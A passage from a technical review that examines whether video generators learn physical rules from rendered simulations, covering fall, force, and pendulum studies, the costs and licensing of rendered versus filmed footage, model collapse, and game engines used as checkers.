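| Open-Sora, fine-tuned on renders | 0.076 | 0.028 |
| Open-Sora, fine-tuned and rewarded for correct optical flow | 0.067 | 0.022 |

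Before fine-tuning, many generated objects hung motionless in the air, and some moved upwards. Afterwards they fell, and the error on real drops was less than half what it had been. This is good evidence that simulated physics can transfer to camera footage. Fine-tuning needed only 5,000 clips, and using up to 20,000 gave no further benefit. Pretraining was important, since a copy whose denoising network started from random weights did much worse on the same clips.

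The predictions were still only roughly right. On real drops, the intersection over union of the generated and true object outlines rose from 0.069 to 0.139. The other generators in the comparison, including the first Sora and Kling 1.5, are out of date, so the fine-tuned model's lead over them is little evidence that it would beat current ones.

The team then tested the model on distances and drops beyond its training range. The training objects were 1 to 3 metres from the camera and, in the range used for this test, fell from heights of 0.5 to 1.5 metres. With objects up to 5 metres away and drops of up to 2.5 metres, the average error in landing time roughly doubled, from 0.091 to 0.187 seconds. This is a serious error because a drop from 2.5 metres takes only 0.71 seconds. Other measures also got worse, but they are harder to interpret because distant objects are smaller in the picture.

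### One picture, many possible falls

A single picture doesn't show scale, so the object could be near and low, with a short fall, or distant and high, with a longer one. A good generator should therefore produce a range of landing times, each with the correct probability.

*PISA Experiments* derives those probabilities. Along the line of sight through the object, suppose each extra metre of depth adds β metres of height. A fall lasting t seconds starts at a height of ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Making the fall longer by a tiny time dt therefore adds gt·dt to the height and gt·dt/β to the depth. If all depths between Z_min and Z_max are equally likely, the probability density of the landing time is

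p(t) = gt / (β(Z_max − Z_min)).

Longer falls are more likely. For example, if both times are possible, a fall of 0.6 seconds should be 1.5 times as common as one of 0.4 seconds.

The team trained the model on a set with a wider range of landing times, then generated 128 videos from each of 50 pictures. Individual videos looked like correct falls from some possible height and distance, but the distribution of landing times was wrong for all 50 pictures, according to a statistical test. The errors weren't trivial, because with samples of this size the test detects a mismatch only if the share of objects that have landed by some moment is off by about 13 percentage points or more.

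Fine-tuning on simulated falls didn't teach the model how likely each outcome is. A film-maker needs only one believable fall, but a robot that uses generated video to plan ahead also needs the probability of each outcome.

### Pushes and wind

In *Force Prompting*, Gillman, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) trained the video generator CogVideoX to respond to forces. One version takes the strength and direction of the wind as input. The other takes a push at a chosen point, represented as a blurred spot that moves faster for a stronger push. They trained the wind version on 15,000 Blender clips of flags, and the push version on 12,000 clips of rolling balls and 11,000 of a swaying carnation. They kept the original generator frozen and trained a copy of its first six layers to process the force. Training took about a day on four graphics cards.

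The wind version was trained only on flags, but it could also generate hair, smoke, bubbles and falling leaves blowing in the requested direction. Gillman and colleagues compared the new versions with the original CogVideoX, which received the force as a sentence in the prompt. Raters thought the new versions followed the force better in 67 to 73 per cent of comparisons for pushes and 84 to 97 per cent for wind. They thought the new versions had more realistic physics in 48 to 53 per cent of comparisons, so there was no clear difference. The renders taught the generator to connect an arrow with movements it could already produce, but didn't make those movements more realistic.

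Variety in the training clips mattered here too. When every training clip showed a single flag, smoke in the generated videos didn't respond to wind, and people's arms billowed like cloth. When the training scenes had no extra, stationary balls, pushing one hot-air balloon in a generated video moved all the balloons. Leaving wind-related words out of the training captions also caused more failures, such as fog that stayed still.

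The model shows some sensitivity to mass. With equal pushes, footballs rolled farther than bowling balls, but the training clips already showed this, with bowling balls four times as heavy as footballs. In a few examples outside the training set, a single book slid farther than a stack of books. The forces have no physical units, so nobody can say how far the book should have moved. The study is evidence of broad control and plausible responses, but it doesn't show that the model's predictions are correct.

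### Swinging lamps

The strongest evidence against pure imitation comes from *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned six pretrained generators, including Wan2.2, on 5,206 rendered clips of a lamp hanging from a ceiling in an earthquake. Each generator receives the first frame and the ceiling's movement, and has to show how the lamp swings. It learns from the ordinary denoising loss, which contains no equation of motion. Before fine-tuning, none of the six produced a normal swing in any of 60 tests. Afterwards, Wan2.2's average error in horizontal position on unseen cases was 18.7 millimetres, less than one pixel.

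A pendulum of length L takes 2π√(L/g) to swing back and forth. The training lamps had effective lengths of 0.81 to 1.51 metres, which give periods of about 1.8 to 2.5 seconds. Li and colleagues also tested lengths of 0.70 and 1.76 metres, which give periods of about 1.7 and 2.7 seconds. They calculated which length best fitted each generated swing. A model that copied the nearest training lamp would give a length that was wrong by 14 to 17 per cent. For Wan and two other generators, the fitted length was beyond the training range on the correct side in every test, and Wan's median error was at most 6.3 per cent.

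Li and colleagues also tested whether the generators reproduced a subtler effect, that wide swings take slightly longer than narrow ones. The period increases by a factor of about 1 + θ²/16, where θ is the largest angle in radians, so a lamp released at 60 degrees has a period 7.1 per cent longer than one released at 10 degrees. Only 1 per cent of the two-second training segments included swings beyond 45 degrees, so the training data contained little evidence of the effect. Five of the six generators still reproduced it when given two seconds of true motion first. The effect remained when the researchers replaced this input with a false swing that lacked it, so the generators weren't just continuing the input's rhythm.

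From a single frame, only Wan reproduced the effect, in three of four runs. Another generator, HunyuanVideo, left the lamp hanging motionless at 60 degrees. A wrong video therefore doesn't prove that the model has failed to learn the rule, since it may have failed to infer the starting position and speed. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) found that generators' internal states contain a signal of whether a scene is physically plausible, even when the videos they generate break the same physical laws. But a signal that a scene is implausible may not be enough to predict what should happen instead.

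Li and colleagues trained Wan on videos of a block that rocks and hits the floor, as furniture does in an earthquake. In the videos Wan generated, the block lost only 31 per cent as much speed at each impact as it should have. Wan also animated the lamp in a real photograph, and it swung with about the right timing. This result is encouraging but comes from a single photograph.

### Why the results differ

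Pretraining explains part of the disagreement with Kang and colleagues. Li and colleagues trained two networks on the same lamp clips without a pretrained generator. Their error on validation clips was about half of Wan's, but their fitted lengths went beyond the training range in only 14 to 18 of 36 tests, compared with all 36 for Wan. When shown three hanging objects, the networks merged them into one in the centre, where the lamp had always been in training.

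But pretraining isn't sufficient. Kang and colleagues also fine-tuned Stable Video Diffusion, an older pretrained generator, on videos of balls moving at constant speed. The fine-tuned model's error was 0.051 within the training range and 0.908 outside it, both much worse than for a network trained from scratch. They attribute this to the difference between internet video and flat coloured balls. The long fine-tuning may also have erased some of what the generator had learned, whereas Li and colleagues froze the original weights and trained only small additions.

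The tests also differ in how far they go beyond the training data. Li and colleagues' longest lamp was 17 per cent longer than any in training, while Kang and colleagues' fastest ball was 50 per cent faster. Internet video contains many swinging objects, so Wan's earlier training may have included pendulums as long as 1.76 metres, even if the fine-tuning set did not.

Chance and network design also matter. Sethi and colleagues trained models to draw circles with radii of 5 to 20 pixels. The models succeeded at 24 pixels but failed from 27 upwards, and increasing the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 images made no clear difference. But when they trained a model ten times to draw arrows at given angles, four runs were accurate at every angle outside the training range and three failed badly at the farthest angles. Changing how the model received the requested size raised its success rate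 outside the training range from 7 to 52 per cent. These experiments used still images, but they suggest that findings from one design or one training run may not apply to all generators.

### A model that answers questions

A vision-language model takes images or video and answers questions in text. *Synthetic Physics as Supervision* (ICML 2026) fine-tuned one such model, Qwen3-VL-30B, on 14,597 simulated scenes with solid objects and fluids. The simulator directly provided the correct answers, and the whole process cost less than $30.

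On PhysBench, a test with 9,786 questions about physics in real-world media, the model's accuracy rose from 40.7 to 47.6 per cent. Chance differences in a test of this size are around half a point, so the gain is real. The model improved on 27 of 39 subtasks but still got more than half of the questions wrong. Simulations with more accurate physics gave larger gains, which suggests that the model learned more than the format of the questions.

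The result shows that a network can apply some of what it learns from simulated physics to real images. It doesn't show that a generator trained on the same scenes would move objects correctly, because this model doesn't generate video, and choosing the right answer takes much less precision than predicting every frame.

### General rules or more cases?

*Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?* (2026) reports that even the best current generators frequently break physical laws. Simulators can supply much more varied examples than the studies above used. *PhysAlign* (2026), for instance, varies the mass, size, elasticity, starting speed and starting height of objects in Blender. Researchers disagree about what a generator would learn from a much wider range of examples.

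One view is that more simulated video would give a generator more cases to match. Its errors would become rarer because fewer requests would fall outside the range covered in training, but it would still fail on those that did. Kang and colleagues' results fit this view. *Phantom* (2026) concludes from these results that the problem is the training objective, which rewards a model for predicting frames. It adds a separate branch to a pretrained generator to model physical dynamics, and reports more physically consistent videos. *World Models* (2026), a survey, leaves open whether watching video can ever be enough, or whether a model has to act on its surroundings to learn how they work.

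The opposing view is that when training clips vary enough, a generator can learn a rule more easily than a long list of cases. Li and colleagues' results support this view for swinging objects, at least when the generator is pretrained. Their lamp clips covered only five lengths, so the coverage didn't have to be wide.

An experiment could test whether wider training coverage teaches a generator a physical rule or only adds cases for it to copy. Researchers would train several generators on the same number of clips but with increasingly wide ranges of length, mass and speed, and test each at increasing distances beyond its own range. The tests would need to go far enough that the two views predict clearly different videos. For example, if the training pendulums are at most 1.5 metres long, a 3-metre pendulum should have a period of 3.5 seconds, while copying the longest training example would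 give 2.5. If wider coverage teaches a rule, the error should stay low well past the edge of the range, and the distance over which it stays low should grow faster than the range itself. If it only adds cases, the error should start rising just past the edge, however wide the range is.

The experiment would need repeated runs, because Sethi and colleagues found that identical set-ups gave different results. It would also need a physical law that can't have appeared in the pretraining video, such as gravity that pulls sideways or grows stronger with height. A simulator can produce such worlds as easily as ordinary ones. None of these studies has tried this with a large pretrained generator.

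How much a developer would have to render depends on whether generators learn physical rules or match new cases to their training examples. Covering ten values each of mass, size, speed, height, elasticity and friction would take a million combinations, even with the same object and scene. A small fraction of those could be enough if generators learn rules, but otherwise the developer would need examples close to everything users might ask for.

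## Could other sources replace rendering?

Instead of rendering clips that are missing from a video generator's training data, a developer can buy or film footage, make better use of existing video, or generate clips with AI. Rendering is needed only where these alternatives can't supply the same examples at a similar price, so the comparison starts with what renders cost.

### What renders cost

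Computing time varies greatly with the method. *HyPER-GAN* (2026), which tests a fast network for making game frames look photographic, found that Unreal Engine without the network ran at 80 to 106 frames a second on one graphics card. *Hypersim* (2020), a set of realistic indoor renders, took an average of 20 minutes per image on a large computing node. *Worlds in One Demo* (2026), which makes training video for robots, falls in between. The table converts the published figures into the computing needed for one hour of video at 30 frames a second.

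| Source | What it renders | Computing for one hour of video |
|---|---|---|
| *HyPER-GAN* | Game scenes in Unreal Engine | 17 to 22 minutes on one graphics card |
| *Worlds in One Demo* | Robot scenes, from three cameras at once | 3 hours on one graphics card |
| *BEDLAM2.0* | People in simulated clothing | 5 hours on one graphics card, plus 115 hours of clothing simulation on 12 processor cores |
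| *Hypersim* | Detailed rooms, as still images | 36,000 hours on a large computing node |

Rendering the *BEDLAM2.0* dataset would cost $1,000 to $3,700 at the rental rates for data-centre graphics processors (GPUs). Its 27,480 clips average just under 10 seconds and total 74.5 hours. Rendering them took 467 hours on PCs with a single graphics card, including 84 hours for depth maps. *Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of the growth of AI video, puts the rent of a data-centre GPU at $0.0006 to $0.0022 a second, or about $2 to $8 an hour. The consumer cards used for the dataset would probably cost less.

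Simulating the clothing took far longer than rendering. The 10,592 simulations averaged 48 minutes each on 12 cores, or about 8,600 hours in total. *Hypersim* paid about 2.6 cents an hour for each virtual processor it rented. At that price, if one core equals one or two virtual processors, the clothing would cost $2,700 to $5,300. The whole dataset would then cost $3,700 to $9,000, which is 13 to 33 cents a clip, or $0.80 to $2 a minute of video. A million such clips would cost $130,000 to $330,000, a small expense for a company that trains large video generators.

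This estimate excludes the cost of labour. A professional designer made 76 new outfits for *BEDLAM2.0*, and a visual-effects studio made 40 hairstyles. Even at a hypothetical $200 each, these would cost $23,200, more than twice the highest estimate for computing. Bought scenes can also need manual work. People spent 369 hours labelling the objects in the *Hypersim* scenes, because a renderer can output which mesh each pixel belongs to but not whether that mesh is a chair.

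AI agents can now do some of this work. *PhysLoop* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that takes a request such as "a falling glass shatters", finds or generates the 3D models, writes the scene and checks the simulation. In a test on ten requests, each finished video cost $29.37, of which $25.07 was for the language model, GPT-6 Astra, and the rest was for a video generator that repaints the render. Developers can spread the agent's cost over many clips by changing the speed, materials or camera afterwards. For simpler indoor scenes, *Action-guided generation of 3D functionality segmentation data* (2025) reports a cost of at most $1 per scene.

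### Licences and variety

Developers who render their own video don't have to download from YouTube, but they still need permission to use the 3D models. *BEDLAM2.0* warns that some of its purchased environments may carry a "no-GenAI" restriction, and leaves it to users to check. The license for *StereoGenBench* (2026), a rendered dataset for generating stereo video, covers the images but not the characters, animations and maps used to render them, so anyone who wants to render more must obtain those separately. Game recordings can also be restricted. Huang and colleagues released theirs for non-commercial use only.

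These problems are easier to solve than the dispute over YouTube. A developer can commission its own 3D models or use free assets, such as the public-domain materials and lighting from the site Poly Haven. Chen and colleagues record the source and licence of every object in a scene, which would be very hard to do for the contents of a scraped video.

Variety is a more serious limit. *BEDLAM2.0* uses 15 detailed environments, each with 3 to 25 filming locations, so it shows at most 375 places, plus 94 panoramic backgrounds. The 8,493 scenes in *StereoGenBench* share 15 character files and 30 animations. A few hundred holiday videos would probably show a wider range of places and people. The low price of a rendered clip is therefore misleading, because the money mostly buys another view of something the dataset already contains.

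### Buying or filming real footage

Real footage costs about as much as the computing for these renders. *Inside Big Tech's underground race to buy AI training data* (Reuters, 2024) quotes a data seller who put the usual price at $2 to $4 for a short video and $100 to $300 for an hour of longer film. Bloomberg reported in early 2025 that AI companies were paying online creators $1 to $4 a minute for unused footage. At that rate, 280,000 hours, a likely size for the filtered Cosmos collection, would cost $17 million to $67 million. Large developers could afford this, but a university group could not. Prices may have changed since then.

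Some companies already rely on licensed video. Adobe says it trained its Firefly video model on licensed and public-domain material, and the start-up Moonvalley says it trained its generator, Marey, only on licensed footage. These products show that a company can build a commercial generator without scraping, but measuring how much quality it gives up would require training the same network on scraped video too.

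Developers can also commission the footage they lack. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Adobe was paying contributors an average of about $2.60 a minute for clips of people walking, showing emotions and doing other everyday things. Dancers and gymnasts would cost more, but even at $20 a minute, 50,000 five-second clips would cost only about $83,000. A control using real footage, which Zhao and colleagues' experiment lacked, would therefore have been affordable.

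Filming cannot compete with rendering when a developer wants the same event many times with small changes. In the robot-training comparison in *LEGS* (2026), an operator took 1.5 hours to record 50 demonstrations, while simulating and rendering 50 took 0.5 hours of computing. To show the same task in a different-looking setting, the operator had to record them all again, but the renderer needed only another 0.1 hours. Ten settings would take at least 15 hours of filming or 1.4 hours of rendering. Commissioned footage also lacks most of the exact labels a renderer supplies, however much the developer pays.

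### Getting more from existing video

Before buying or rendering anything, a developer can choose and caption its existing clips better. Zheng and colleagues measured how much this matters using their clips of moving letters, because they knew exactly what each clip showed. They trained a generator with 800 million weights on 150,000 two-second clips, varying how many clips contained one, two or three letters. The table gives the PSNR of the letters in decibels, where a rise of 3 means the squared error has roughly halved.

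| Training clips | Tested on one letter | Tested on two | Tested on three |
|---|---|---|---|
| One letter only | 12.4 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Two letters only | 8.6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| Three letters only | 8.2 | 10.4 | 10.1 |
| Equal mix | 12.8 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| Two-thirds one letter | 9.6 | 10.4 | 10.8 |
| Two-thirds three letters | 12.5 | 12.6 | 12.7 |

The model trained on the equal mix beat each specialised model, even on that model's own kind of clip. Zheng and colleagues suggest that models learn colour and direction clearly from simple scenes, and learn how objects share a space from complex ones. The poor result with two-thirds one-letter clips is odd, because that model did worse on single letters than the model trained only on one-letter clips. Each mixture seems to have had only one training run, so chance may explain some of the differences. An equal mix of clip lengths also worked well,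 while models trained on a single length did badly on other lengths.

Caption errors did more damage. The score was 12.4 decibels when 99 per cent of the statements in the captions were correct, but 6.6 decibels when 95 per cent were, which is almost four times the squared error. This may be partly because errors add up within a caption. A caption for three letters contains at least 21 statements, so 81 per cent of such captions are entirely correct when 99 per cent of statements are, but only 34 per cent when 95 per cent are.

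Leaving details out of captions did less harm than getting them wrong, and was easier to repair. When one statement in ten was missing, fine-tuning on complete captions brought the score back to normal, but when one in ten was wrong, fine-tuning on 5,000 correct captions recovered only about half of the drop in score for single letters. When half or more of the statements were wrong, fine-tuning barely helped. Models trained on captions that mentioned only 30 per cent of the details needed two to four times as much computing to learn equally well.

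These numbers won't apply directly to filmed video. Real captions don't give angles and speeds to one decimal place, and an AI captioner's mistakes follow patterns, while the experiment's were random. But the results support correcting captions before adding footage. Since renders come with correct captions, a developer might also use them to train a better captioner.

Training on the same clips several times also stretches a collection. For language models, Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, found that repeating a dataset R times after the first pass is worth about

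1 + 15·(1 − e^(−R/15))

datasets of new text. Four passes (R = 3) are worth 3.7 new datasets and 16 passes are worth 10.5, while no number of passes is worth more than 16. Nobody should assume the same figures for video. Diffusion models may tolerate more repetition, because each pass blends a clip with different noise. Zheng and colleagues trained for about 100 passes, and the quality of the output levelled off without getting worse. With real footage, heavy repetition also makes it more likely that a generator will memorise clips and reproduce them, which is a legal problem as well as a technical one.

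Balancing and repeating existing footage weaken the case for rendering additional ordinary scenes. But neither can add an event that nobody filmed, and they leave the case for rendering rare events and exact camera paths almost unchanged.

### AI-generated video and model collapse

A developer can also fill gaps with clips from an existing generator, which needs no 3D models and can show almost any subject, but the clips aren't especially cheap. *Measured from the feed* reports commercial prices of $0.07 to $1.50 for clips of 5 to 8 seconds. It also estimates that an 8-second clip takes about 525 seconds on a data-centre GPU, or 66 seconds of computing per second of video. Rendering the pictures in *BEDLAM2.0* took about 5 seconds per second of video, on less powerful cards.

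The better-known objection is model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose variety. Suppose a generator learns only the spread of people's walking speeds, by measuring ten clips. The average squared distance of the ten speeds from their own mean is typically 10 per cent smaller than the true variance, because the speeds lie closer to their own mean than to the true one. If the next generator learns from ten clips made by the first, the variance typically shrinks by another 10 per cent. Starting from a variance of 1, the expected value is 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35 after ten generations and 0.005 after fifty, when the generated people all walk at nearly the same speed.

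Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, found this kind of loss in several types of model. They fine-tuned a language model on real text, then fine-tuned each new model on the previous one's output. Later models increasingly produced what was already common, and some ended in repetitive nonsense.

The experiment is an extreme case, since developers don't normally throw away their real data. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10 per cent of the original text in each generation, the models got only slightly worse. Similarly, in the walking example, if five of the ten clips in every generation are newly filmed, the expected variance never falls below about 0.82. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically that, for a simple linear model, the error grows with every generation if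 new data replace the old. If the new data are added to everything that came before, the error never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times its first value. The paper reports the same pattern in experiments with larger networks.

Variety also shrinks much more slowly in a large dataset than in a set of ten clips. With 100 million clips, sampling alone would take about 69 million generations to halve the variance. Rare subjects are more vulnerable. If a generator produces an average of three clips of a subject per training set, there is a 5 per cent chance (e⁻³) that the next set will contain none. Strong guidance towards the prompt also makes output less varied, and a larger dataset doesn't fix that. The practical danger is therefore that unusual content slowly disappears and new generators copy the older one's mistakes. Developers can limit both problems by keeping their real footage and identifying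 it as real.

Renders don't have this feedback loop because a renderer doesn't learn from the generator's output. The hundredth dataset from a script is as varied as the first and has the same biases. In Chen and colleagues' data, for example, the wind in one flag scene blows at either 3 or 6.5 metres a second, and Kang and colleagues' models often got speeds wrong inside a wide gap like that. A fixed bias is easier to find and correct than one that grows, since the developer can read the script and add the missing values. But the loop returns if AI models supply the objects or repaint the frames, and Chen and colleagues do both.

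### Game engines as judges

Game engines might also be useful for checking a model's work. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic Game Development as a Verifiable Trajectory Data Engine* that crawled video shows what happened in one place but, however much is collected, provides no score for something a model has just generated. Models that write code improved quickly through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training favours those with high scores. Running the code provides the score. For video, developers mostly use human ratings or measures such as FVD, which are costly or unreliable.

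A game engine can run a scene much as a computer runs code. It can test whether objects overlap, whether a stack stays up and whether a character can reach the exit. It can't tell whether the scene is what somebody wanted, so Zhou and colleagues add a person's decision to accept or reject it:

reward = 0.65h + 0.35e if the scene passes every required check, and 0 otherwise.

Here h is the person's decision and e is the engine's score, both between 0 and 1. A scene that the person accepts (h = 1) and the engine scores at 0.8 earns 0.93. The same scene earns 0.28 if the person rejects it and nothing if it fails a required check.

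The experiments test only small parts of this proposal. In the main one, a model learned from 720 examples to predict whether a reviewer would accept a change to a scene in the Unity game engine. With both kinds of feedback, it was right 66.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and 12 points better than the best alternative. But these figures come from the best of eight runs, picked by their test scores, so they are probably too high. In a separate test of making Unity scenes, the combined reward scored 0.820 on average, only slightly above the 0.793 from engine checks alone.

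The wider claims have weaker support. Training first on other Unity examples raised the score on new ones from 0.25 to 0.75, but that score came from an AI judge, the kind of measure the paper criticises. People did review the judge's decisions. Accuracy on engine labels stayed below 1 per cent in every condition. On one set of simulated robot tasks, adding data made by the system improved the score by 48 per cent, from 18.3 to 27.2. Ordinary data augmentation reached 25.6, and results varied so much between runs that the 1.6-point difference could be chance.

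None of these experiments trained a video generator, and doing so would raise a problem that code doesn't have. The engine can check for a collision because it stores the position and shape of every object. A generated video contains only pixels, so software would first have to reconstruct the scene, and its errors would affect the reward. For generators with camera controls, *WorldReward* (2026) instead trains a vision-language model to compare two videos piece by piece and pick the one that follows the camera commands better. This works on any video, but the vision-language model is also learned and can be wrong. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that engine checks can be exploited too, for instance if a collision test is too loose, and that they haven't shown any transfer to the real world.

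Chen and colleagues come closer to using an engine to check video. Their agent turns each request into conditions that a program can check. In one scene, a ball turns a paddle wheel, which must then touch a second ball and push it at least 45 centimetres. The video generator Seedance 2.5 repaints the render only after the simulation passes. People compared the results on 100 requests, rating plausibility and realism out of five.

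| System | Requests completed | Physical plausibility | Visual realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5 alone | 73 | 3.80 | 4.29 |
| Simulation without repainting | 80 | 3.94 | 2.59 |
| Full system | 85 | 4.06 | 3.72 |

The simulated events were more often correct, but the videos looked less real, even after repainting. Repainting can also change the motion, and the engine can't check the repainted video, so a language model inspects it instead. When people reviewed samples from the 100,000 videos that had passed every check, they reported a physical error or a change from the simulated motion in 17 per cent of their judgements.

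These studies have used engines to help produce and select better clips, but not yet to improve a video generator. Chen and colleagues describe fine-tuning on their videos as the next step. To learn whether checking the videos matters, they would also need to fine-tune a second copy of the generator on the same number of unchecked videos from the same scenes. Otherwise, any improvement could come from the extra simulated footage alone.
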